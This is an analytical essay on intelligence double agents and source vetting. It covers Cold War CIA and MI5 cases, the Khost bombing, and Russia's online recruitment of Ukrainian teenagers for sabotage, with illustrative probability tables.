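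The damage went well beyond Nosenko. According to the 1976 study, almost all the CIA's human sources of strategic intelligence on the Soviet Union and its allies between 1949 and 1970 were volunteers. Even Penkovsky had so much trouble getting a response that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. After Angleton left in 1974, Redmond saw the agency swing too far the other way. Officers refused to believe their own sources could be controlled, particularly when promotions were at stake.

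### How many good sources is it worth losing?

Suppose 100 people volunteer to a service, and 20 of them are controlled. The service's test flags 80 per cent of the controlled volunteers and 15 per cent of the genuine ones. If the service rejects everyone flagged, it turns away 16 controlled agents and 12 genuine sources. It accepts 68 genuine sources and four controlled agents.

The service can change the balance by requiring more or less evidence before it rejects someone. The percentages in this table are invented, but services do face this trade-off.

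| How strict the test is | Genuine sources rejected | Controlled agents accepted | Controlled share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 50%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 10 | 12% |
| Moderate: catches 80%, wrongly flags 15% | 12 | 4 | 6% |
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly flags 50% | 40 | 1 | 2% |

The strict test keeps out three more controlled agents than the moderate one but also rejects 28 more genuine sources. It is worth using only if accepting a controlled agent does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a genuine source. The harm might be that great if the agent would learn the names of other spies, but it probably would not be if the service tells its sources very little and checks what they report.

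The right choice also depends on how many of the volunteers are controlled. If 70 of the 100 were controlled, more than a third of those who passed the moderate test would be controlled, and a cautious officer could reasonably remain suspicious. If only five were controlled, nearly four-fifths of the people the test rejected would be genuine.

Adding a second test of the same accuracy could help. If the two tests' errors are unrelated and the service rejects only people who fail both, it loses about two good sources but accepts about seven controlled agents. If it rejects anyone who fails either test, it accepts about one controlled agent but loses 22 good sources. The errors are often related, though. In Moscow, the same contact rules made it harder to question Zhomov, check his motives and set him tasks.

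The enemy can also learn how a test works and prepare an agent to pass it. A test that catches 80 per cent of ordinary dangles may catch far fewer of those designed by someone like Ames.

A service can delay its decision on a doubtful source by keeping the source at a distance, revealing little and continuing to test, as Gerber and Redmond intended to do with Zhomov. This takes time and money, but it gives the service a chance to correct a mistake. The service may eventually discover that a source it accepted is controlled, but it will rarely learn what a volunteer it turned away could have told it.

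## How could nearly every agent in a country be controlled without the sponsor noticing?

Comparing agents' reports does not protect the sponsor if the enemy controls all the agents. In Cuba and East Germany, the CIA relied for decades on networks made up largely, and perhaps entirely, of double agents.

### Three witnesses or one author

Suppose three agents tell the CIA that a certain factory makes military radios. The agency's analysts had thought this as likely as not, and each agent is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. If the agents work separately, the first report raises the analysts' confidence to 80 per cent, and all three raise it to 98 per cent, because three people would seldom make the same mistake.

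If one enemy officer writes all three reports, the second and third add no evidence to the first, and the officer may have chosen the story regardless of what the factory makes.

The analysts usually can't tell which situation they are in. The last column of the table shows what they should believe if they allow a one-in-five chance that a single officer writes every report and would mention radios whether or not the factory makes them.

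| Number of agents, all in agreement | Belief if the agents are certainly independent | Belief if there is a one-in-five chance of a single author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 59% |

Even this modest suspicion removes most of the value of the extra reports. Ten matching reports are less convincing than three, because ten honest agents who are each wrong a fifth of the time would all be right only about once in nine tries. A careful controlling service, like Britain's Twenty Committee, therefore keeps its agents from agreeing too closely.

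### How doubles outlast genuine agents

An enemy is very unlikely to control every agent in a country unless something connects the cases. Even if it had an 80 per cent chance of controlling each recruit, independently of the others, it would control all of a group of forty only about once in 7,500 tries.

One reason is that a security service removes genuine agents and leaves its own in place. Suppose a sponsor has ten genuine agents and ten doubles. If the security service arrests a fifth of the remaining genuine agents each year, about one is left after ten years. Doubles then make up about 90 per cent of the network, even though the service has added none. If the service turns the agents it catches instead of arresting them, the figure is about 95 per cent. The doubles will also have served longest, so the sponsor will probably trust them most.

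New recruits do not easily correct the sponsor's mistake. A genuine new agent who contradicts ten established doubles seems to be the one lying, and the CIA apparently rejected one honest volunteer because of what the KGB dangle Zhomov had reported. A sponsor may also expose new agents to the enemy by telling them to contact old ones for help, as the Abwehr did in Britain and SOE did in the Netherlands.

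### The Cuban doubles

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s had been a double agent. Some had been loyal to Fidel Castro from the start, and Cuban intelligence had turned the others later. The columnists' CIA sources said that false reports from these agents had reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan.

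Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, puts the number of Cuban doubles at about four dozen. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, which summarises his research, says they worked over a 40-year period. That cannot be right, because Castro had held power for only 28 years when Aspillaga defected.

Castro knew what Aspillaga could reveal, so Cuba lost little by exposing the doubles. On 6 July, Cuban state television began a series called "The CIA War Against Cuba". The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes film of American diplomats in the woods outside Havana, marking benches and picking up bags, unaware that anyone was watching. Later that month, ten self-declared doubles held a press conference. They displayed radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, along with hollow rocks in which they said the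 CIA had left money. One of them, Eduardo Leal, said the CIA had awarded him a medal at the suggestion of its director, William Casey. Cuban television showed 27 doubles in all.

The broadcasts were also propaganda. Cuba accused 151 people who had worked at the American mission in Havana of spying, and the ten agents said the CIA had spread dengue fever, although their only evidence was that CIA officers had asked them about health conditions. But the claim about the double agents is much better supported. The radios and films were physical evidence, and Aspillaga, who had just defected, had told the CIA much the same thing as the government he deserted, which is about as independent as two sources get in espionage.

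One former senior American counterintelligence official suspected that Aspillaga was misleading the CIA, and told the Miami Herald that he "sounds more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. But if Cuba had sent Aspillaga, it would have sacrificed dozens of working double agents to make him believable.

The claim that nearly every agent was a double is harder to confirm. Aspillaga could know which agents Cuba controlled, but he could not count genuine agents whom Cuba had never found. Working out the share would require the CIA's full list of its Cuban recruits, which is not public.

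The agents' jobs suggest how Cuba did it. All ten at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. They included an airline cabin inspector, a tuna-boat captain, a merchant seaman and several trade officials, and some had met CIA officers in Spain, Panama, India or Japan. Travelers are convenient to recruit because a foreign officer can meet them away from their own security service. But the Cuban government decided who could travel, so it could fill these jobs with people who would report any approach. This resembles, on a national scale, the patient kind of provocation that Begoum calls a stake-out.

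The CIA also underestimated its opponent. Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst quoted in Spyscape's *How Cuban spies became world class intelligence traffickers*, writes that until 1987 the Cubans were seen as "bush-league amateurs". Spyscape says the Cubans had deliberately encouraged this impression.

It is not clear whether polygraph tests caught any of the Cubans. Sullivan (2017), in *CIA and the Polygraph*, lists successes from his three decades as an agency examiner but mentions no Cuban case. The tests did catch other doubles. One, caught in 1979, was a Czech whose service had trained him to beat the polygraph. In a letter published as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Rejoinder on Polygraph*, Sullivan adds that he gave this test for Aldrich Ames and that another of Ames's agents turned out to be a double. Sullivan defends the polygraph and would probably have welcomed a Cuban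 example, though secrecy may have prevented him from using one. If the tests had exposed many of the Cubans, Aspillaga's news would hardly have been such a shock.

### The East German doubles

After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, officers of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, made an even stronger claim. Markus Wolf, who had run its foreign intelligence service, wrote that by the late 1980s not one CIA agent in East Germany was genuine. Each had either changed sides or worked for the Stasi from the beginning. In a 2009 book, two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, said the Stasi had detected every CIA operation on East German territory. They also admitted that the Stasi had never placed an agent inside the CIA, so it apparently took over the CIA's network without anyone like Ames to help.

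According to the Washington Free Beacon, Wolf identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, then sent him double agents. Each recruit would have looked to the officer like a separate success, although the same service had sent them all.

East Germany was also an exceptionally hard place to keep a secret. In *East German foreign intelligence as history*, Friis, Macrakis and Müller-Enbergs report that the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 agents or informers, together about one in 57 of the country's 16 million people. Before 1989, Western officials thought it had only about 22,000 staff. Anyone who relied on that estimate would have badly underestimated the chance that colleagues or neighbours would report a genuine agent.

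Former American officials broadly confirm the failure. Robert Gates, who directed the CIA from 1991 to 1993, said that double agents in Cuba and East Germany had duped it, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years. Neither man said what percentage of agents were controlled. Fischer calls the East German failure "wall-to-wall". He is not a neutral witness, because he sued the CIA in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case. But Gates and Inman had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure by their own agency.

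The evidence that every agent was a double is weaker than the evidence that most were. Like Aspillaga, the Stasi officers could not have known about agents they never detected, and they had reputations to promote. Friis and colleagues explain that the officers' service destroyed most of its foreign intelligence files before German unification, so historians cannot fully check the officers' claims. The number of agents was probably small. Fischer counts nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union combined. If about four dozen were Cuban, at most about fifty were East German.

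The CIA said in its defence that the doubles had supplied some good intelligence even while the Stasi controlled them. This is probably true, since most feed material is accurate. But the Stasi chose what to include, and a sponsor with no independent agent in the country would have struggled to tell which parts were false.

### Careers built on recruitments

Paul Redmond, the former CIA counterintelligence chief, thinks the agency made itself easy to deceive by overreacting to James Angleton. The Los Angeles Times' *License to Spill* reports that under Angleton, the CIA presumed all its agents in the Soviet Union were doubles, so Gates, then a young analyst, could not rely on them. In the 1970s many officers came to dismiss questioning people's loyalty as "sickthink". Orleans quotes Redmond as saying that this reaction, under William Colby, destroyed counterintelligence at the CIA and led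 to "the flowering of opposition-controlled cases".

Redmond's account cannot explain everything. If Aspillaga was right, the Cuban deception began in the early 1960s, when Angleton was at the height of his power. In that case, the CIA was accepting double agents from Cuba while treating nearly every Soviet volunteer as a fraud.

Fischer and Redmond both blame careerism, which could explain what happened in both periods. An officer who recruits an agent gets credit immediately, but proof that the agent is a double may take ten years to emerge. By then the officer has probably moved to another post. An officer who raises doubts earlier gives up a success and perhaps a promotion.

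The officer who recruited or runs an agent often knows the most about the case, so that officer's judgement carries a lot of weight. Managers may fail to correct the officer's mistakes if the recruitment reflects well on them too. Most other people can't object because the case is kept secret from them, and those who do know about it may be afraid to offend a prized source, as some managers were with Zhomov.

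An agent should normally depend on the handler, but Orleans points out that Zhomov's handlers depended on him. They could threaten to expose him or stop cooperating, but neither threat was much use if they wanted his information. Orleans sees a possible parallel in FBI cases where senior criminals worked as informants and exploited their handlers' trust to commit more crimes.

During the Korean War, South Korea sent teams of agents into the North to gather intelligence. In 1951 a new CIA chief arrived in Seoul and ordered polygraph tests for the agents who came back and for others involved. The tests revealed that the Chinese had taken over the operation and had killed or doubled many of the agents. Sullivan credits the polygraph, but it probably mattered just as much that the new chief was an outsider. He had not built the operation, so he had little to lose by finding out that it was worthless.

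The CIA had no such way to correct its Soviet reporting in the late 1980s. In 1995 it admitted that over roughly the previous eight years it had issued 35 highly classified reports based on information from double agents, and 60 more from sources it suspected Moscow of controlling. The agency's inspector general recommended reprimands for several senior officers and three former directors, including Gates. The directors replied that nobody had told them about the sources.

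### What Abwehr officers stood to lose

German officers had similar reasons to believe in their agents in Britain, who brought them jobs, money and prestige. The same motive may help explain why the Abwehr kept accepting OSTRO's invented reports.

Nikolaus Ritter, the Hamburg officer who ran Arthur Owens, is the main example of someone who may have known the truth. Early in 1941 MI5 sent Owens, its double agent SNOW, to meet Ritter in Lisbon, along with Walter Dicketts, a confidence trickster whom MI5 wanted the Germans to recruit. On his return, Owens said he had told Ritter that the British controlled his radio. The Twenty Committee considered giving up its double agents, because the Germans had linked several of them to SNOW. But the Abwehr took no obvious countermeasures, and the committee carried on.

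According to one post-war account, Ritter knew that the British had uncovered his agents but kept quiet because he was afraid of what his superiors would do. Another says that until his death he believed Owens (SNOW) had been loyal and that Dicketts had betrayed them. Both could be true, since Ritter could have trusted Owens and still realised that the British had caught Owens. If he had reported that Owens was under British control, his superiors would have had to doubt every agent connected with him, including TATE, and therefore much of Ritter's own work.

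There is little reason to think that the whole Abwehr knew the agents were controlled, since British decrypts showed that Berlin believed their reports. The decrypts could not reveal doubts that an officer kept to himself, so a few others may have suspected. But anyone the British had fooled had a good reason to say after the war that he had suspected all along.

If Ritter did keep silent, it did not save his intelligence career, which ended anyway after the FBI arrested the Duquesne ring.

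## How do double-agent operations go wrong for the service running them?

Arthur Owens, MI5's first double agent, had worked as SNOW since the start of the war. In March 1941 he came home from the Lisbon trip on which Ritter may have learned that MI5 controlled his British network. Nobody could prove or disprove Owens's account of the trip, and MI5 closed his case within weeks.

### Two agents, two stories

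An earlier operation had also gone wrong in May 1940, when MI5 sent Owens and another double agent, BISCUIT, out on a trawler to meet Ritter in the North Sea. According to *Double Agent Snow*, the two agents grew more and more suspicious of each other, until BISCUIT panicked, locked Owens up and ordered the boat home. They told the Germans that bad weather had kept them away.

Walter Dicketts, who went with Owens to Lisbon, had worked in air intelligence in the First World War but could not get a commission in the Second. He noticed Owens and began following him and the head of MI5's double-agent section, thinking he was tracking German spies. MI5 recruited him under the codename CELERY. In Lisbon he was to find out what Owens's real relationship with the Germans was and, if the Germans would take him, go on to Germany.

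Owens later said that Ritter had accused him of working for the British. Owens said he had confessed everything, including the radio, and had warned Dicketts. Dicketts said he had not been warned. He went to Germany, where the Abwehr interrogated him thoroughly, showed him round Hamburg and let him go after about three weeks. The two men returned to England together, bringing £10,000 and fountain pens fitted with detonators.

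Masterman, who helped to question Owens, wrote that the doctrine of the Trinity was straightforward compared with the case. If Owens had confessed to the Germans, it was unclear why they had paid him and let Dicketts leave alive. Perhaps Dicketts had changed sides, or perhaps the Germans were paying to keep open a channel they now knew the British controlled. Masterman thought it most likely that Owens had invented the confession because his double life had become too complicated for him. A doctor who examined Owens found no physical cause for the illnesses he complained of and called him "a consummate liar".

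MI5 could close the case without deciding who was telling the truth, because either Owens had confessed and the Germans knew MI5 was writing his messages, or he had lied to MI5 about what it most needed to know. In April MI5 radioed Hamburg in his name that his health and nerves had failed and that he was packing up the set. British codebreakers then read a message from Ritter showing that he did not quite believe this.

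Ritter's conflicting post-war statements do not settle the matter. According to the National Archives' description of Owens's file, Ritter denied the confrontation but admitted that the case was finished for other reasons.

The damage spread because MI5 had let its agents get to know each other. More than a dozen other doubles appear in Owens's files. The cases of BISCUIT, CHARLIE and CELERY ended with his, although CELERY made one more fruitless trip to Lisbon. G.W., a former member of Owens's network, survived as a double agent because he had built a separate link to the Germans through the Spanish embassy.

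Later in 1941 MI5 tried to protect its remaining agents by running one case badly on purpose. It impersonated a Belgian seaman, SCRUFFY, hoping that the Germans would see through the deception and conclude that the British were bad at running double agents. The Germans failed to notice, and MI5 had to drop the case.

### A signal kept in reserve

MI5 had more reason to trust Lily Sergeyev, a French journalist of Russian origin. According to The National Archives, she had offered to work for German intelligence specifically to double-cross it, and came to England in 1943. MI5 called her TREASURE and put Mary Sherer, whom it describes as its first female agent runner, in sole charge of her.

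Sergeyev quarrelled with MI5 itself, partly over her dog. The Independent's *Spy's love for her dog put D-Day secret at risk* describes how an American officer took the dog to her sister in Algeria but then brought it back to Gibraltar. In March 1944 Sergeyev went to Lisbon to collect a radio from her German case officer. Some of her clothes disappeared on the way back, and MI5 was reluctant to pay for them. At about the same time she learned that the dog had died.

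On 17 May, three weeks before D-Day, Sherer reported that Sergeyev had confessed to having a secret signal she could use in her transmissions to warn the Germans that the British controlled her. MI5 had checked captured parachutists for this kind of trick but had less reason to expect it from a volunteer.

A warning would have wasted her reports and could also have helped the Germans work out where the invasion was coming. Sergeyev had been telling them that she spent her weekends in Bristol and saw hardly any troops moving in the south-west. If they knew that MI5 had written this, they could infer that the south-west was in fact full of troops, which would point towards Normandy. The deception planners had worried about this so much that for a time they wanted to use only GARBO's network.

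Her confession could not prove that she had never given the warning. But Masterman did not mention her in his 1945 list of six dangers that nearly wrecked the system before D-Day, which may mean MI5 was satisfied that she had not given it.

### The friend who knew too much

Masterman's list of dangers included Johnny Jebsen, an Abwehr man in Lisbon who wanted to help the British. Jebsen was a friend of Dušan Popov, MI5's TRICYCLE. In September 1943 Popov reported that he was "absolutely sure" Jebsen knew he was working for the British. By the end of the month Jebsen had agreed to work for them too, and MI5 codenamed him ARTIST.

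Jebsen told the British enough about Germany's best agent in England for them to catch him. The agent was GARBO, whom the British already controlled. An ordinary security service would have arrested him, so when GARBO kept transmitting, Jebsen could easily guess that he was working for the British.

Bringing Jebsen to England would have exposed the double agents. The Germans would have assumed that he had named every agent he knew of, and when no arrests followed, they would have realised that the British already controlled the agents. But if he stayed in Lisbon, the Gestapo might seize him. GARBO's case officer was so worried that at the end of February 1944 he recommended leaving GARBO out of the invasion deception.

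Early in May the Germans tricked Jebsen into leaving Portugal and took him to Germany. He could betray Popov and the agents linked to Popov, and the Germans could infer from what he told them that GARBO was also a double agent. They could then have worked out that the army opposite Calais was largely imaginary. MI5 closed Popov's case, including its radio, and shifted more of the deception to BRUTUS, a Polish officer, but kept running GARBO.

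That was a gamble, though there was some evidence that the Germans suspected Jebsen only over his financial dealings, and D-Day arrived before they had worked out the rest. Masterman asks what else MI5 could have done, and by May that was a fair question. He concedes that MI5 had relied too heavily on Jebsen, particularly on his own opinion of how safe he was.

MI5 had survived another leak a few months earlier. Prisoners on the Isle of Man had found a way to signal between two camps, one of which held JEFF, a double agent whom MI5 had interned as unreliable. Late in 1943 Britain repatriated Erich Carl, a German from the other camp who was probably an Abwehr agent. MI5's investigators thought it almost certain that Germany now knew about JEFF and highly likely that TATE was compromised too. The Germans did nothing, perhaps because they only half believed the story.

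### Katrina Leung and her handler

MI5 knew it had a problem with Owens, but the FBI trusted Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, for most of two decades. FBI agent James J. Smith recruited her in 1982 to report on China, and the FBI eventually paid her about $1.7 million. She was valuable partly because Chinese officials, including intelligence officers, also trusted her.

Smith also began a long affair with Leung, as did William Cleveland, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor in San Francisco. In 1991 Cleveland heard a recording of a woman passing information to a Chinese intelligence officer and recognised Leung's voice. Smith confronted her, assured his superiors that he had dealt with the matter, and remained her handler until he retired nine years later. Leung later told investigators that she had taken classified papers from the briefcase he brought to her house and copied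 them.

The Justice Department's Inspector General reported in 2006 that the FBI had done little to follow up repeated warnings about Leung and had not supervised Smith closely enough while he ran her. Smith's affair with Leung gave him even more to lose than most handlers if she turned out to be a double.

The FBI arrested Leung and Smith in April 2003. Prosecutors charged Leung with copying and keeping secret documents, not with giving them to China. They then made a plea agreement with Smith that barred him from discussing the case with her or her lawyers. In January 2005 the judge dismissed the charges against her because the agreement had denied the defence access to its most important witness. Leung later pleaded guilty to a tax offence and to lying to the FBI about her affair with Smith, and received probation.

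No court ever decided whether she had worked for China, and her lawyers insisted that she was loyal. The uncertainty hurt the FBI almost as much as proof would have, because it had nearly twenty years of her reports and no reliable way to tell which of them Chinese intelligence had shaped.

### The source at Khost

Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites under another name. Jordanian intelligence arrested him in January 2009, held him for a few days and believed it had persuaded him to spy on al-Qaeda. He went to Pakistan's tribal areas that spring. He sent back a video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda figure and then reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, the organisation's second-in-command.

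The CIA badly wanted Zawahiri and arranged to meet Balawi on 30 December at its base near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. None of its officers had ever met Balawi. He had agreed to change sides within days of his arrest, and Begoum thought that agents who were doubled after being detected were the least likely to change their loyalty. The video was weaker evidence than it looked, because an agent working for al-Qaeda could get one more easily than an agent deceiving it.

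Weeks earlier, a Jordanian officer had warned a CIA officer in Amman that Balawi might be leading them into a trap. The CIA officer suspected professional jealousy and did not pass on the warning. At the base, the guards let Balawi's car through the gates without searching him, to keep his identity secret and show him respect. More than a dozen people had come out to meet him. He detonated a bomb under his clothes, killing his Jordanian handler, the Afghan driver and seven Americans who worked for the CIA.

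In October 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta announced that an internal inquiry had found that the agency had not fully vetted Balawi or taken enough security precautions. The inquiry blamed failures across several parts of the CIA, including poor communication. Panetta disciplined nobody, but he set up a group within the agency's Counterterrorism Center to vet sources.

The decision to meet Balawi is easier to defend than the decision not to search him. A service may have to take chances on a source it can't test if he might lead it to Zawahiri. But searching him at the outer gate did not require anyone to doubt him. He might still have set off the bomb, but with far fewer people nearby.

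### Begoum's rules

Begoum had drawn up twenty rules for running double agents in 1962, and several of them apply directly to these failures.

Begoum recommends testing agents continuously, which includes watching for changes in their motives. Begoum also warns officers not to label an agent "anti-Communist", for example, and then stop trying to understand them. MI5 could not have predicted from Sergeyev's dislike of the Nazis how she might react to a dog's death or an unpaid bill. Smith had a clear reason to start testing Leung again in 1991.

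An officer should also reread the case file from time to time, because new information can change the meaning of old facts. The file should already have a dated record of all feed material, but that record cannot include papers an agent takes from a briefcase.

Begoum is firm that a double agent should learn nothing about the service's other sources or what the service knows, and should work only with the information they bring in. Junior officers may want to impress an agent by seeming to know everything, but Begoum thinks an experienced double will find discretion more reassuring, since an officer who keeps other people's secrets will probably keep the agent's too. MI5 broke this rule repeatedly with Owens and could hardly have followed it with Jebsen, who learned about its other agents from the German side.

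The officer should decide early how the operation will end if it has to. Simply dropping the agent leaves "an unsupervised hostile agent in place". If another security service is going to take over, it should do so while the case is still worth having. MI5 locked Owens up, but in August 1941 a fellow prisoner reported that Owens was preparing to escape with a guard's help. The National Archives says he remained interned until September 1944 and kept volunteering information, some of it useful. A service in peacetime usually can't imprison a former agent without a trial, so it needs another way to end the case.

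Begoum's twenty rules have gaps. Almost all of them concern the agent, and the main protection against a bad case officer is a rule to report to headquarters quickly and in detail. Smith could follow that rule while reporting only what suited him. None of the rules mentions searching an agent for weapons. Begoum was writing about services that wanted their double agents to come back with information.

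### What the service owes to other people

A double agent's family may be in more danger than the agent. FATHER, a Belgian pilot who worked for MI5, had a wife and children under German control. MI5 therefore could not let him send anything obviously false, which made him less useful.

MI5 was prepared to treat Owens's family very differently. In April 1941, it planned for an officer to take Owens's partner Lily Bade, their baby and his adult son to Wales if the Germans invaded. If the enemy was about to capture them, the officer was to take "all necessary steps" to keep Bade and the son out of German hands. *Double Agent Snow* interprets this as an order to kill them and points out that nobody had proved Bade guilty of anything. The historian Christopher Andrew calls wartime instructions of this kind the only known case of an MI5 director approving such executions. MI5 repeated the order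 about Bade that December, but the Germans never invaded.

Bystanders face smaller risks without their consent. In November 1941 MI5 staged a sabotage attack on a food store at Wealdstone, in north-west London, to restore the Germans' faith in JEFF and his partner, MUTT. The fire had to be big enough to get into the newspapers but small enough for the fire brigade to put out. The officers had trouble waking the two elderly fire guards and luring them away from the bomb, and were nearly arrested by a keen local policeman.

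Sometimes a service keeps a useless case going for the agent's sake. Begoum says that when the enemy had caught an agent and turned them back against the service, American officers often continued to play along, because the agent might stay alive as long as the enemy found the operation worthwhile. By contrast, the British knew Jebsen was afraid of the Gestapo but left him where he was, because moving him would have endangered the invasion. He disappeared in German custody before the war ended.

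### Successes made to order

A double-agent operation can also mislead the government that pays for it. The Soviet services sometimes brought a controlled agent home after a year or two to denounce Western spymasters on the radio. Begoum thought they did this mostly to get more use out of operations that were ending anyway.

Wiswesser (2026), a former CIA officer, believes that Russia's services now do something similar for an audience at home. In *The Kremlin Files*, a column first published by The Cipher Brief, he explains that the Russians call their double-agent cases "operational games". In passages quoted by Briefly's *The Kremlin Files*, he argues that the cases supply statistics and "success stories" that make the services look effective to their political masters, and ultimately to Putin. Western services use double agents too, he writes, but they don't lie to their own governments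 about how a case began or present it afterwards as a real counterintelligence success.

A security service could send a dangle to a foreign embassy, wait for a diplomat to accept the offer, and then announce that it has caught a spy. The diplomat really was trying to collect secrets, but the service has not found a traitor or stopped a leak, because the supposed traitor was its own dangle. In an annual total, the case looks the same as a genuine discovery.

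Wiswesser spent his career working against these services, and in the quoted passages he gives no figures for how many cases they inflate. The incentive he describes is real enough, but it isn't unique to Russia, as the CIA's Cuban and East German recruitments showed. The CIA officers, though, had mostly been fooled by the other side before they misled anyone at home, whereas in Wiswesser's account the Russian officers know from the start that the spy they have caught is their own.

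## What happens when spies and saboteurs are recruited online, unseen?

Almost every sponsor described so far met its agents before relying on them. Since the spring of 2024, Russian intelligence officers have recruited Ukrainians they know only through a messaging app, more often to burn or blow things up than to collect secrets. Ukraine had arrested more than 700 of these recruits by June 2025, about 175 of them under 18, according to Perepechko's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. Most knew what they were doing, though some had been tricked. The figures come from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU, or SSU in its own English texts), which is also the main source for how the recruitment works.

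### From an advert to an arson

A typical case began when a 16-year-old in Kyiv looked for quick money in Telegram channels and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, replied. According to the SBU's *SSU and National Police detain 16-year-old FSB agent*, the boy's first task was to put up anti-Ukrainian leaflets. The handler then promised him much more money for burning military vehicles. The boy photographed two possible targets, waited for approval, and had to film the fires. He was supposed to be paid in cryptocurrency afterwards. The SBU considers the arson a second test, meant to show whether he would do such work regularly.

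The handler told him that the cars only had to look military. The FSB was paying for the videos as much as for the fires, because it wanted to use them to claim that a pro-Russian underground was at work in Ukraine.

Other recruiters use job sites, dating services and online games. In Kharkiv, they presented the work as a quest in which children aged 15 and 16 went to assigned locations and sent back photos and videos, according to the SBU's *SSU and National Police detain minors in Kharkiv who spied for FSB*. The children worked in two separate groups. In the Odesa region, the SBU's *SSU and National Police detain six minors who burned AFU vehicles* reports that the Russians threatened and blackmailed school students aged 13 to 15 when they tried to stop. An early task therefore tests the recruit and also gives the handler leverage, because a recruit who has set a fire has a crime to hide.

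### What a trial task tests

A small first task, such as putting up leaflets, shows that a recruit will follow instructions and send proof of the work. It reveals very little about who controls the recruit, because a security service would readily let its own agent carry out such a task.

An easy task can even make the handler's position worse. Suppose 100 people answer an advert, and ten of them tell the SBU and carry on under its direction. Perhaps 40 per cent of the genuine recruits complete the first task, because many lose their nerve or interest. Perhaps 90 per cent of the controlled ones complete it, because they have a case officer encouraging them. That leaves 36 genuine recruits and nine controlled ones, so the controlled share has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent.

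A serious crime is a better test, because a security service can't let a soldier's car burn every time an agent needs to prove himself. If half the remaining genuine recruits carry out an arson, and the SBU stages one for a third of the recruits it controls, 18 genuine and three controlled recruits are left. The controlled share falls to 14 per cent, still higher than at the start. These numbers are invented, but the handler can't find out the real ones.

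### Doing without trust

A handler who never meets a recruit gives up most of the ways of testing a source. The handler can't watch the recruit's reactions, have someone follow the recruit to see whether they visit the police, or even be sure who is holding the phone. The handler still has the recruit's messages and pictures, the local news, and sometimes the phone's location. An AI system that recruited people would be in the same position.

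In return, the handler can work from Russia, where Ukraine can't arrest them, and can write to far more people than any officer could meet. The recruit usually knows only a nickname, so a captured recruit does much less damage to the network than Sebold did to the Duquesne ring. Radio Svoboda's *СБУ встановила особу співробітника спецслужб Росії* reported in June 2026 that the SBU had identified a Russian officer who recruited children in Odesa. The SBU had caught four of his agents two years earlier.

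A handler can also treat recruits as expendable. On 11 March 2025 two boys, aged 15 and 17, were carrying a bomb near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk when their handler set it off remotely. The older boy died and the younger lost both legs. Olena Semykina, an adviser to the head of the SBU, says in LB.ua's *Olena Semykina* (2026) that the handler had tracked them by phone.

Another case suggests that some handlers care little about a recruit's loyalty. A 17-year-old in Kyiv was under house arrest, accused of burning soldiers' cars, when he messaged his FSB handler that he was ready for more work. An ordinary intelligence service would suspect that the police had turned him. According to the SBU's *SSU prevents another terrorist attack in Kyiv*, the handler instead sent him the location of a hidden bomb and told him to plant it at a military recruitment centre.

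The SBU intercepted the instructions and arrested the boy on his way to the target, so the Russians lost the bomb and the hiding place. The handler may not have known about the arrest. But if, as the SBU says, the plan was to kill the boy in the explosion, then whose side he was on mattered little beyond those losses.

### How the SBU gets inside

A recruiter who writes to thousands of strangers will reach some who report the approach. The SBU makes reporting easy with a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man". The SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’* lists what people can report, including which app the recruiter used, the proposed target, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) gives the total as 5,000 by April 2025, and Semykina put it at more than 18,000 in February 2026.

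SBU officers also give talks in schools. A few days after one of these talks, a student in the Ternopil region reported an approach, and Semykina says the student's report prevented a crime and identified the handler. Semykina does not say whether the student kept writing to the handler under the SBU's direction, which would have made the student a double agent.

The SBU often arrests recruits in the act. In April 2026 it caught a teenager planting two bombs near a police station in Kremenchuk and seized devices that showed his contact with a Russian handler, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Teen recruited by Russia caught while preparing terror attack in Ukraine* (2026). Waiting this long produces strong evidence, but a mistake can let the attack go ahead. In May 2025 a woman whom the Russians had recruited online shot Serhii Sternenko, a well-known volunteer, in the leg outside his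 home. SBU officers were evidently nearby, because they arrested her on the spot, but they did not stop her from firing.

The Russians have responded by imitating the SBU. They have made fake copies of the chatbot, according to the SBU's *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot*, so a frightened teenager trying to report a recruiter could reach the Russians instead. They also telephone people, claim to be SBU officers and ask for help against a supposed traitor. Other people receive a forged summons and an offer to drop the case if they carry out a task, according to the SBU's *SSU warns* (2026).

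This trick defeats the reporting system, because people who think they already work for the SBU have no reason to contact it. Semykina describes a retired soldier who could not believe, even after his arrest, that he had been working for the other side.

### What the figures leave out

The SBU's annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026), counted 870 acts of sabotage or terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than the year before. The agency stopped 262 plots at the planning stage. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 870 include those 262, so the SBU prevented between 23 and 30 per cent of the plots it knew about. The proportion was similar in the first part of 2026, when the agency prevented 84 of more than 300, according to its *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026).

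These are a wartime agency's own figures, and it has good reasons to publicise its successes, including to deter potential recruits. The figures also leave out the recruits it never found. Spying is easier to miss than arson, because someone who photographs a depot and goes home may leave no trace.

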